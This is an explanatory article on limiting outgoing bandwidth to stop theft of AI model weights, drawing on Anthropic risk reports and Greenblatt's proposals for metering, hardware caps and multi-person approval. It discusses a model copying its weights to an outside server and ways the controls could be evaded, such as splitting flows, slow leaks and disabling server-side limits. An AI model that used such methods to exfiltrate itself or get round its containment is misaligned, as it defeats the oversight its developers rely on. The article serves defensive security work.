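Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Unusual bandwidth use could already reveal a theft, and security systems could then block the traffic. Introducing the controls also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

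Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still describes the limits only as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It doesn't give the maximum transfer rate or the time needed to detect a theft, so outsiders can't check whether the rate is low enough for a theft to be detected before it is complete. The ASL-3 protections also aren't meant to stop governments that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

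The same report considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could copy its weights to an outside server and keep itself running there. Anthropic rates its security for model weights as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It relies more on three other points: its monitoring would probably catch a failed attempt, it had found no hidden goals that would lead the model to try, and an escaped copy could probably do relatively little damage. Anthropic therefore didn't rely mainly on bandwidth limits to contain its own model.

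Anthropic has since published a newer risk report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), concern about AI systems' hacking abilities led to changes throughout the report, including in its appendix on weight security.

### Making ordinary traffic fit

At about four bytes a token, a limit of one megabyte a second lets a text service send 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. A service with 500,000 answers in progress would need 100 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte could be sent out in under three hours. Logs, backups and research data also need bandwidth.

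Some legitimate transfers move as much data as a theft of the weights would. Anthropic offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so the weights presumably have to move between data centres at times. A limit low enough to slow a thief would also hold up these transfers, so they need an exception.

The developer can compress the answers so that they need less bandwidth. Greenblatt suggests placing copies of a weaker model, one the developer can accept losing, both inside and outside the protected data centre. Both copies make the same predictions about what the strong model will write next, so the protected data centre has to send only the information needed to correct them. Greenblatt was "radically uncertain" how well this would work but thought a hundredfold reduction plausible. With that reduction, the service with 500,000 answers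 in progress could return to a limit of one megabyte a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* supports the general approach, since text is very compressible, and proposes stricter limits for more capable models.

Greenblatt also hoped to cap the total amount of data that leaves the computers while a model is in service. If that total were smaller than the weights, the guarantee would no longer depend on anyone noticing a theft. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and it writes 10 trillion tokens for users during its time in service. Those answers come to 40 terabytes uncompressed, or 0.4 terabytes if compressed a hundredfold, which is less than half the size of the weights. A thief who could compress the weights tenfold could still fit them into that total, but would have to use a quarter of all outgoing traffic, which people would probably notice.

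Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated a 25% chance that bandwidth limits could cheaply rule out any theft except physical theft, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful extra defence without a strong guarantee.

Complete isolation is stricter than a bandwidth limit. Anthropic's 2025 report described bandwidth controls as a step towards "airgapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A model that serves customers still has to send its answers out, so even a largely isolated system needs a limit on that outgoing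 traffic.

### Adding up small flows

The limit has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers. If each of 1,000 servers may send one megabyte a second, together they can send a terabyte in about 17 minutes without any of them exceeding its own limit. The shop had the same problem when it gave each agent a separate bucket. A single meter at a shared exit caps the total without dividing it among the servers in advance.

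A data centre may have several exits, such as an internet connection, a private line to a business partner and a link for backups. The maximum rate at which data can leave is the sum of their limits. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes research systems that block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved routes. This restricts where data can go but doesn't limit how much can go there, though a short list of routes makes the total easier to measure.

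An extra tenth of a megabyte per second may not look unusual on any one day, but it adds up to a terabyte in 116 days, and an alarm triggered only by sudden jumps could miss it. The meter should therefore also total the data sent to each destination over weeks and months, so that staff can ask about any large amount that no known use explains.

The size of permitted traffic doesn't show whether it is what it appears to be. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves a model's server to an incoming request, so that a program inside can't start a transfer unprompted. It also proposes checking the answers in case they contain hidden data. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which had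 so far revealed one harmless fault.

### Where the limit has to be

An intruder with administrative control of a server can turn off any limit that the server's own software enforces. If the company doesn't trust the servers, it therefore has to measure and limit their traffic with separate equipment that all the traffic passes through and that nobody can reconfigure from the servers. Anthropic describes its controls as "network-level", which suggests that they don't depend on each server limiting its own traffic.

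Greenblatt proposes a data centre with a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. At the entrance, splitters would send a copy of the signal in each fibre-optic cable to several independent meters, some built with different manufacturing processes, so an intruder would have to defeat all of them. The outgoing cables would also have a physical limit on their data rate, so copying out the full set of weights would take a long time even if every meter failed.

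Nobody can raise that last limit by changing a setting, which protects it from stolen passwords and from any AI agent that manages the network. But if the company underestimates its traffic, customers have to wait while someone installs new equipment. A limit on cables also doesn't stop a person from carrying a storage drive out of the building, so Greenblatt would have guards search everyone who leaves.

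### Who may raise the limit

One careless exception to a bandwidth limit can undo months of protection. If an engineer raises the limit to one gigabyte per second for an hour to move a backup, 3.6 terabytes can leave in that hour. An exception is safer if it names a destination, a maximum amount and an expiry time. An exception for 200 gigabytes to one backup site lets out at most 200 extra gigabytes at any transfer speed.

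Exceptions, like large increases in the shop's refund limit, should need approval from more than one person, so that a single stolen password isn't enough. Anthropic applies such a rule to access to the weights themselves. An employee who needs access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic's report doesn't describe this rule for changes to the bandwidth limit, but the same reasons apply. Lowering the limit or cutting off traffic should need only one person, because every minute spent finding a second adds to T.

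An AI model shouldn't count as an approver of changes to the bandwidth limit if the limit is also meant to contain that model. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, but a change to the bandwidth limit is not routine, even if it alters only one number.

Two approvals add little if neither person looks closely. Anthropic found this weakness with its coding agent, which usually asks employees before it runs commands they haven't already allowed. The employees' reviews seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless. Staff who approve dozens of bandwidth exceptions a day would probably become careless too. The company can keep exceptions rare by setting a higher everyday limit, but that leaves less time to catch a thief.
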